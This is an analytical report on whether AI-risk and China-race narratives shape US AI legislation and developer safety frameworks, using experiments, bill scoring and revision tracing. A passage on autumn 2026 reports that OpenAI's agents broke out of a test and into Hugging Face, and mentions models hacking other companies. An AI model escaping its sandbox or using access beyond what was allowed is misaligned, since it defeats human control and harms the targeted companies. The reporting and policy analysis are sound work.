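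In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They showed participants five headlines about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

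The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people rate AI as less capable of causing present harms, which would have been a sign of distraction from those harms. In the first study, that rating rose by 0.18 points. Participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

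The second study produced one contrary result: people who read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they adjusted their p-values to account for results that look significant by chance. The adjusted p-value for this result was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found a rise of 0.11 points instead. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. A simple average of the two estimates is −0.16, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

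That is good evidence about how people react to a handful of headlines, but most critics are worried about institutions. A person can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less angry about biased hiring software, but a committee with time for only one more hearing has to choose between the two topics. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

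The experiments also do not show that greater fear of catastrophe increases demand for rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, people who thought AI high-risk were more supportive of regulating it, and political ideology made no difference. Together with the finding that the safety story raises perceived risk, this does not establish that the story increases support for regulation. The survey result is only a correlation, and people who already favour regulation may be more willing to call a technology risky.

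### A trial that measures sponsorship

A modern replication of the email experiment should measure something legislators do in public. Cosponsorship, in which a legislator formally adds their name to a colleague's bill, is the best main outcome because it is on the record and does not depend on a floor vote, which many bills never get. Researchers can also record votes.

Emails are probably too weak for this. To compare two groups, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of legislators needed in each group is:

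n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of legislators who cosponsor without and with the story. If 5 per cent would cosponsor a bill anyway, and a story raised that share by 34 per cent, as it did for engagement, p₂ would be 6.7 per cent and each group would need about 2,990 legislators. But cosponsoring a bill takes far more commitment than clicking a link, so the rise could be smaller. If it were 10 per cent, p₂ would be 5.5 per cent and each group would need about 31,200 legislators, while the country has only about 7,400 state legislators.

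A face-to-face briefing is a stronger treatment. The political scientist Adam Zelizer describes a useful model in an interview, the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise*. Working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. This design tests information about particular bills efficiently, but it would suit stories about AI less well, because a legislator who hears a catastrophe warning about one AI bill will remember it when considering the next.

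Each legislator should therefore hear only one kind of story. With four groups, all legislators would receive the same facts about the same four AI bills in their chamber. One group would hear only the facts, and the other three would each also hear either the race, safety or opportunity story. The briefer would not recommend a policy to any group, so that the groups would differ only in the story they heard.

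Suppose that legislators cosponsor 10 per cent of such bills without a story, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 13 per cent. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or 1,772 observations per group. Each legislator supplies four observations, one for each bill, but these are not independent because some legislators cosponsor almost everything. If the correlation between one legislator's decisions is 0.1, the researchers must multiply the number of observations by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3. That makes 2,304 observations, or 576 legislators, per group.

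| Design | Cosponsorship without and with a story | Legislators per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, two groups | 5% and 6.7% | About 2,990 | About 5,980 |
| Email, two groups | 5% and 5.5% | About 31,200 | About 62,500 |
| Briefing, facts alone against one story | 10% and 13% | 576 | 1,152 |
| Briefing, facts alone against three stories | 10% and 13% | 768 | 3,072 |

The number in the last row is larger because making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so each one needs a stricter threshold. Briefing 3,072 legislators would take about 40 times the effort of Zelizer's study. A team with less money could test the race story alone.

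Two of the four bills should restrict developers and two should loosen rules. A race story that raised support for the looser bills by three points and lowered support for the stricter ones by three would have an average effect of zero, so the researchers would need to compare the two kinds of bill. Roughly the same number of legislators would be enough to detect the six-point gap. The researchers could also finally test the distraction claim on an institution, by checking whether legislators who heard the safety story cosponsored fewer bills on matters that no briefing had mentioned, such as discrimination in hiring.

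Legislators talk to one another, which could hide a real effect. According to the Niskanen Center, they take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so a senator who heard the race story may pass it on to one who was supposed to hear only facts, making the groups look more alike. To measure this, researchers could brief a quarter of the members in some chambers and three quarters in others, again at random, and compare the unbriefed members. If those members cosponsor differently in the heavily briefed chambers, the briefings are spreading.

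## Testing whether stories predict the fate of bills

A briefing may persuade a legislator to cosponsor a bill that later dies in committee, or that passes only after its sponsors have removed most of the duties it imposed. To find out whether stories affect laws, researchers have to record what happened to each bill and compare bills that people told different stories about. Researchers can't assign stories to real bills at random, so party, money, outside events and the contents of the bills could also explain any difference in outcomes.

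### Scoring the outcome

In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have restrained AI developers, and in 2025 the US Senate rejected a measure that would have freed them from state rules. Listing both only as failed AI bills would group a defeat for safety advocates with a defeat for much of the industry, a problem that using five separate scores avoids.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
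| Adoption | 0: no bill yet; 1: introduced; 2: through one chamber; 3: through both; 4: signed into law |
| Bindingness | 0: advice or voluntary commitments; 1: binds only public bodies; 2: places legal duties on companies |
| Direction | +: restrains AI developers; −: frees them from restraints |
| Strictness | 0: no duties; 1: disclosure or incident reports; 2: outside audits; 3: a ban on releasing dangerous models, or a government power to stop them; 4: official approval or safety standards before release |
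| Durability | How long the measure stays in force before repeal, a court defeat or a federal override |

The adoption scale comes from *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to each state in each year. A measure's strictness score is that of its toughest provision. If the measure frees developers from rules, its score is that of the toughest kind of rule it would remove.

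| Measure | Adoption | Bindingness | Direction | Strictness | Durability by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 3 | 2 | + | 3 | Never in force |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | 2 | 1 | − | 4 | Never in force |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 4 | 2 | + | 1 | In force for 11 months |
| Executive order on state AI laws (2025) | Issued | 1 | − | 0 | Any president can revoke it |
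| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 4 | 2 | + | 1 | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 4 | 2 | + | 2 | Starts in 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (2026) | 1 | 2 | + | 3 | Pending in Congress |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | 1 | 2 | + | 4 | Pending in Congress |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | 0 | 2 | + | 4 | Discussion draft |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

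The federal scores rely on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills would all let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release, and SAFE AI would set safety standards and place government evaluators inside companies. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

The strictness scores are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 3 to 4, and averages of them mean little. They also don't capture differences at the top of the scale. MONITOR and SAFE AI tie, although Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI stronger, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow.

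Carvão and colleagues distinguish policies that restrict an activity from policies that enable it, but a single bill can do both. SB 53, for example, places duties on developers and also sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster.

Pending bills may still pass, so counting them as failures will make recent stories look ineffective. Parinandi and colleagues avoid this problem in their main model by following each state year by year. A state scores 0 each year until it adopts its first AI law, scores 1 in that year, and then leaves the data.

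Durability takes the longest to measure. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. When California enacted SB 53, Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that Congress could still override it.

### The stories behind the measures

The table shows the stories told about four measures whose fate is known. It uses the "every story" rule, so a text can count for more than one story.

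| Measure | Supporters | Opponents | Whoever decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safety | Race | Governor: safety and opportunity |
| SB 53 | Safety | Race | Governor: opportunity |
| Federal moratorium | Race | Societal harm, states' rights | Senate: no single story |
| Executive order | Race | Societal harm, states' rights | President: race |

The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that its proponents warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition. Senator Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, so a researcher who used this vote to measure senators' views would record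 him as an opponent.

The executive order of December 2025 had a similar aim. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding, again on the ground that the country was in a race. The order needed only the president's signature, so comparing its "success" with the moratorium's failure reveals more about the two procedures than about the race story used to justify both.

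Sponsors of the 2026 federal bills mostly told the safety story, sometimes with race language. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote of having heard for years about "the existential threat to humankind". He also mentioned AI's great opportunities, but only as a courtesy and without naming any obstacle to them, so a coder would record only safety for MONITOR.

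Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), an article on the first version of the FRONTIER Act, quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, promising to protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" and keep the country "the global leader in AI". His statement does not meet the inclusion rule for race because it mentions no rival. Representative Erin Houchin's statement meets the rule and uses the race story to support regulation. She said in a press release from the Office of Rep. Trahan that innovation and guardrails were "both" necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

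### SB 1047 and SB 53

The two California bills make the best comparison because Senator Scott Wiener wrote both and both went to Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed the first on September 29, 2024 and signed the second exactly a year later. Process tracing, which tests a causal claim by looking for the evidence that each step would leave behind, can help show what changed.

Newsom's own words suggest that a more convincing safety story does not explain why he vetoed a bill in 2024 and signed one in 2025. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) already agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. The 2025 announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), does not mention a catastrophe.

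Both documents include the same boast, that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In 2024 the figure introduced a warning about curtailing innovation, and in 2025 it supported the claim that regulation and a thriving industry go together. Because the figure appeared with both decisions, it cannot explain why they differed. Neither document mentions China, although opponents had emphasized it. Transformer reported that a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

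The supporters' story changed. A co-sponsor quoted by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". A year later, the same office presented SB 53 under the heading "SB 53 balances AI risk with benefits". But a senator will naturally describe a milder bill more mildly, so the story may have changed because the bill's contents did.

The contents had changed a great deal between SB 1047 and SB 53. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), SB 1047 would have required risk assessments and safeguards subject to outside audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a new state board. SB 53 has no such audits, ban or board. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, sets up incident reporting and protects whistleblowers. In *Newsom Vetoes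 SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the first bill was less demanding than it sounded, since it mostly told companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Even so, SB 1047 could have kept a company's product off the market, whereas the penalty for breaking a promise under SB 53 is a fine.

The objection Newsom stressed most in his veto message does not explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. He wrote that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. But SB 53 also applies only above a computing threshold, and it places its heaviest duties on the largest companies. If this objection had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

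The coalition changed too. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom enlisted a group of experts on the day of the veto to help the state write better rules. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed the new bill, but GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last attempt to stop it.

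By 2025, Newsom also had less reason to wait for federal action. In 2024 he cited the safety guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing, but added that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. By September 2025 the Trump administration had renamed the institute and changed its duties, and the governor's office justified SB 53 partly by the federal government's failure to act. *California Enacts Landmark AI Safety Law, Setting National Precedent* describes Newsom as the most forceful Democratic voice against Trump, so he might also have welcomed a law that the president disliked.

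The weaker bill and the broader coalition are the best-supported explanations, but they are hard to separate because concessions in the bill won allies. There is some evidence from New York that the contents mattered. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The changes removed the ban, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the maximum first fine as $1 million. Two Democratic governors have now accepted disclosure rules and refused a release ban. Drafts and meeting records from their offices could show who asked for the changes and whether anyone used the race story to get them.

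### Whether race talk leads to deregulation

The broadest claim about narrative and AI law is that talk of a race with China produces deregulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. This belief assumes that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that moving faster makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. So a country might permanently lose its safety rules for an advantage that lasts less than two years.

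These are arguments that the bargain is bad. They do not show that the race story causes deregulation, because a legislature could accept a bad bargain for some other reason. Abiri supports the causal claim with a series of examples in which officials and companies used the story against regulation. He calls the moratorium the clearest expression of the idea, but the moratorium failed. He also argues that the idea survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want simple stories. If so, those interests might have produced the same policies without the idea.

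*US-China AI Race* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, documents uses of the race story in disputes that began well before ChatGPT. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a reply to any proposal to split up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that antitrust bills in the House would endanger national security. Former defence and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all 12 signatories had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or worked with. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race to argue against a federal privacy bill.

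Neither those antitrust bills nor the privacy bill became law. But Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, also opposed the privacy bill because it would have overridden California's stronger protections, and her objection is enough to explain why it never reached a House floor vote. The AI Now Institute also records officials rejecting the race argument. Biden's 2021 order on competition said that the answer to foreign monopolies was not to tolerate domestic ones, and China was taking action against Alibaba and Tencent at the time. This record is good evidence that companies use the race story against regulation, but much weaker evidence that the story stops bills from passing.

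One reply to both works is that the rivalry is real. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. If legislators resist new rules because they have correctly judged a rival's strength, the rivalry itself may be influencing them more than the stories told about it. A researcher could test this by checking whether policy follows changes in Chinese capabilities or only changes in American rhetoric.

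The order of events in January 2025 fits neither explanation well. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order. According to Transformer, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 proved the president right. Trump had promised the revocation during his campaign, so R1's success could not have caused it, but Sacks used that success to justify it afterwards. Someone who coded only Sacks's statement would have recorded a story leading to deregulation, even though the deregulation came first.

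A second reply is that race talk has also led to restrictions. The Biden administration used it to justify the chip export controls of October 2022, which limited what American companies could sell. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of using computing power as a chokepoint partly to people who worried about AI safety. The controls rule out the simple claim that a politician who fears China will want fewer rules of every kind, but they do not refute Abiri, who writes about safety oversight of developers.

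State laws more directly challenge the claim that race talk is enough to prevent regulation. California, New York and Illinois all enacted rules for developers while the race story was prominent in Washington, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the president's order against state AI laws. The story may still have weakened these laws. It could also matter more to the president and Congress, who are responsible for foreign policy, than to state legislators.

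### Party, money and the economy

Party is a rival explanation because it can affect both the stories that legislators tell and the way they vote. Suppose a legislature of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats votes on a safety bill. Eighty Republicans and 20 Democrats tell the race story. Thirty per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats support the bill, whether or not they tell that story. Support is then 40 per cent among those who tell the race story and 70 per cent among those who do not. Party explains the whole 30-point gap, which disappears when the researcher compares members of the same party.

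Parinandi and colleagues examined how much party mattered, using the 181 state AI bills that a national database listed from 2018 to 2022 and more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators in 32 roll calls on AI bills. Two coders sorted the bills into those that protected consumers and the rest, which mostly promoted economic development. Democrats and liberals were more likely to vote for the consumer protection bills, while votes on the other bills showed no clear partisan pattern. Party-line voting also grew faster on AI than on other subjects, and by the last year it was higher than average.

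At the state level, party mattered less. States in which Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to adopt an AI law, but this result was significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). The governor's party and the legislature's average ideology made no significant difference. High unemployment and high inflation were both associated with fewer adoptions. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared that taking up a technology people associate with job losses would make them look indifferent to voters' economic worries.

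That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 27 of the 181 bills became law, and the researchers listed 15 possible influences on adoption, which leaves fewer than two laws for each. Inflation was a single national figure for each year, so it had only about six values, and its apparent effect could be due to anything else that changed from year to year. Unemployment was highest in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short. The results still give researchers a reason to control for economic conditions. During a recession, a state might adopt fewer AI laws while its politicians talk more about growth, which would make it look as if the opportunity story had stopped the laws.

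Jacobson and colleagues studied such debates to see how AI became partisan. In Idaho in 2019, Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased. When opponents denied it, Chaney said the main problem was that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. He then dropped the bill's requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept the requirement for public access. The amended bill passed with support from both parties.

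Illinois's 2019 law on AI analysis of job interviews, which required employers to notify applicants and get their consent, had bipartisan support. A 2021 amendment that made some employers report applicants' race drew Republican opposition. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' software passed on party lines, but some of its vocal opponents voted for limits on facial recognition the following year. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that talk of transparency maintained bipartisan support, while talk of racial bias connected AI to an older partisan dispute.

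In Idaho, however, the story and the bill changed together, so we can't tell which change won the votes. The Colorado bills also drew different witnesses. Industry groups and civil rights organisations clashed over the insurance bill, and no academics testified on it. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. The study is also of limited use for predicting a bill's fate, because all four cases became law. If many failed bills had also stressed transparency, the advice to stress it would look much less useful.

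The same uncertainty applies to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Wiener may have found a less divisive story, but he also proposed what Jacobson and colleagues would consider a softer policy tool. In their survey, 67 per cent of Democratic state legislators and 38 per cent of Republicans preferred formal government regulation of AI to softer forms of oversight.

Lobbying is even harder to separate from narrative because the same money often pays for both. Meta funded a group that ran advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China pull ahead. A separate political fund, launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that would help China gain superiority, as Transformer reports. If legislators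 in the districts with the most advertisements vote against regulation, they may have believed the narrative, feared political spending against them, or both.

To separate the effect of the story from that of spending, a researcher would need some legislators who heard the story but faced no spending, and others who faced spending without hearing the story. Strictness is also a better outcome for this test than adoption, because lobbying may weaken a bill without defeating it. Companies spent heavily against both SB 1047 and SB 53, and only SB 53 became law, so adoption alone could suggest that lobbying had no consistent effect. If the industry's main achievement was to remove the audits and the release ban, that would show up in the strictness score but not in the adoption score.

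### Incidents and the autumn of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, and several bills followed within days. On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, links the bill to the break-in. Moran was backing a shutdown requirement similar to one in SB 1047, which a Democratic governor vetoed in 2024.

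The timing does not show that the incident accomplished what the safety story could not. Moran had been asking about the risks of automated AI research since 2025, well before the incident. Houchin cited the break-in when the FRONTIER Act appeared, also on July 23, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had already published a draft on June 4. The incident may have won the bill supporters or changed its contents, but it did not start the bill. Illinois legislators probably passed SB 315 before the break-in as well, since they normally finish their main session by the end of May.

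The office of Rep. Whitesides, a sponsor of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, says the bill "responds directly" to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. Legislators rarely name the argument that prompted a bill. But a press office has reasons to associate a bill with prominent signatories, and drafts from before the statement would be a better test of whether it influenced the bill.

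President Trump's change of tone is harder to explain. On September 14, the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) said he still opposed regulation. By early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Yet in early December, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House task force had given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

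The timing does not fit a simple account in which the break-in changed the president's mind, because he called the danger a hoax about two months after it. Between his September and November remarks, people inside the AI companies issued warnings, alarm grew in Congress, and there was diplomacy with China and a midterm election campaign. Any of these could have contributed to the change. A before-and-after study that attributed the whole change to the safety story would be counting the effects of everything else that happened in those weeks as effects of the story.

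The race story does not explain the change well, since Trump told it before and after. It could still have limited how far he moved, and his condition about China suggests that it did. The race story's influence is often hard to test because a story that nearly everyone tells all the time cannot explain why policy differs from one month to the next, but may still rule out some policies.

Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws also narrowed during 2026. The June draft would have overridden some of these laws for three years. By July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act had limited the override to three specific functions. A statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte shows that the act's supporters were still arguing for uniform rules instead of a state patchwork. By December, none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws. In her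 office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" and argued that companies could not keep writing their own rules while their models hacked other companies.

Party politics could explain the new bills, although Jacobs's reasoning suggests the incidents were decisive. The bills came out around or after the November election, and Hashim and colleagues expected Democrats to take control of Congress in January. Obernolte's name is missing from the revised FRONTIER Act, so its sponsors may have given up Republican support when they stopped trying to override the states. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who praised it for leaving room for her state's own safeguards.

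The legislative calendar also affects whether bills pass. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The same week, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone. With so little time left, the failure of any bill to pass that autumn would not show that the safety story had failed.

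### How many bills a test needs

Comparing large numbers of bills would help to average out such accidents, but the numbers have to be very large. In the data that Parinandi and colleagues used, about 15 per cent of state AI bills became law. Suppose that bills whose opponents tell the race story pass only 10 per cent of the time, while others pass 15 per cent of the time. By the same formula as for the cosponsorship trial, each group needs:

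n = 7.85 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.15 − 0.10)² = 683

That is about 680 bills per group, or nearly 1,370 in all. The calculation also assumes groups of equal size. If only one bill in ten involves the race story, the researcher needs about 330 bills with the story and 2,940 without it, or roughly 3,270 in total. If legislators in ten states copy the same bill, those ten bills add less information than ten independent ones.

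Splitting the 181 state bills into two groups of about 90 would give the study only a 17 per cent chance of detecting the true gap of 5 percentage points. It would probably find nothing, and a careless reader might conclude that stories do not matter. A statistically significant result would also be misleading, because with groups this small the observed gap has to be almost 10 points, nearly twice the true gap, to pass the usual threshold. Journals and journalists tend to prefer significant findings, so the studies that people hear about could greatly exaggerate the power of stories.

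The six decided measures in the scoring table are too few for a statistical test. Four took effect or will do so, and two failed. There are 15 ways to choose four measures out of six, so a story that featured in four of them would match the four successes by chance one time in 15, or 6.7 per cent of the time. Even that perfect match would miss the 5 per cent threshold. The six measures also include both restraints on developers and attempts to remove them, which makes a test harder still.

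Congress will not produce the missing cases soon. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, put the number of AI bills in Congress in the dozens. Adding state bills on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring software would make the sample much larger, but few people tell stories about extinction or China when they debate those subjects, so the added bills would be of little use for studying the laws that matter most here.

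For laws on the most capable models, comparing legislators voting on the same bill is more promising. The text, the date and the preceding incidents are the same for all of them, so those factors can't directly explain why two members of one party voted differently. The researcher would code what each member said before the bill appeared, then compare members of the same party who had received similar donations and represented similar districts. For the Kill Switch Act, the researcher would check whether Republicans who had warned about losing control of AI before July 2026 were more likely to cosponsor it than Republicans who had not.

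## Testing whether race arguments predict weaker company safety commitments

With company safety frameworks, unlike bills, a researcher can compare successive versions from the same developer to see which promises it weakened and whether it gave competition as the reason. Developers also revise their frameworks far more often than legislatures pass laws on frontier models.

### Tracing a promise between versions

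A framework mixes promises with background about risk, so the researcher first lists the promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counts any statement that commits a company to a practice, however loosely. "We will test" and "we may test" both count. "We test every model" also counts, because a description of current practice in a policy document works as a standing promise.

The researcher then looks for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and gives it one of six codes.

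| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | No material change | A company renumbers its capability levels |
| Strengthened | The commitment demands more | Anthropic's oversight trust gains the power to approve outside reviewers |
| Weakened | The commitment demands less | Microsoft moves a review of its framework from every six months to at least every twelve |
| Removed | No counterpart remains | Anthropic drops a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances |
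| Relocated | It survives only in a companion document or a list of recommendations | Anthropic moves independent checks of its security to a legal compliance document |
| Added | It has no predecessor | Anthropic promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals |

A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Zhu ranks the strength of an obligation by its wording, with "must" and "will" at the top, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". If a commitment becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and marks it as mixed.

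Companies usually publish some account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu's silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from that account. It has two versions because companies often mention a change without saying whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Microsoft, for example, mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog but did not say that reviews would become less frequent. Zhu calls such a change "partially announced".

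strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

### What twelve revisions changed

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven had revised theirs, which produced 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments, including new ones, across 12 of these pairs.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The earlier versions contained about 540 commitments, many of which did not change, so roughly 43 per cent were weakened, removed or relocated. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the 230 make up 48 per cent of all changes. Excluding mixed changes makes less difference, lowering the 75 per cent to 70.

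Companies published accounts of their changes for eight of the 12 revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64 per cent were silent under the strict reading and 30 per cent under the lenient one. In one case, Google DeepMind's definition of a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had included an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

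The study's main weakness is that no human coded the commitments independently of Zhu. A Claude model coded them first, Zhu wrote the codebook and settled the disputes, and other Claude models coded the rows again as a check. Two of those models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, with alphas of 0.92 or higher. Alpha was only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, so it is safer to quote.

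Anthropic makes the Claude models, and the company's two revisions account for about a third of the material changes. Nothing suggests that the models were biased towards Anthropic, but a check by people or another company's model would be more convincing.

Zhu also found that companies announced weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones. Under the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. The finding therefore depends on the distinction between announced and partially announced changes, which coders disagreed about most.

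A marked-up comparison of the two texts, called a redline, solves much of this problem because it shows every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for the largest one.

### What counts as a race argument

The word "race" doesn't reliably show what a company is arguing for. OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "race to the bottom on safety" in a sentence limiting how far the company may relax its safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses "Race to the Top" for the hope that companies will copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers.

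Competitor clauses and race reasons are more useful to record. A competitor clause lets a developer relax safeguards, or makes them conditional, depending on what rivals do. A developer gives a race reason when it explains a revision by the danger of falling behind. A framework can have a competitor clause without a race reason.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that six of 13 developers' frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the wording as of October 2025 and shows, based on Zhu's corpus, whether a newer version had appeared by September 2026.

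| Developer | Provision in October 2025 | Newer version? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Yes |
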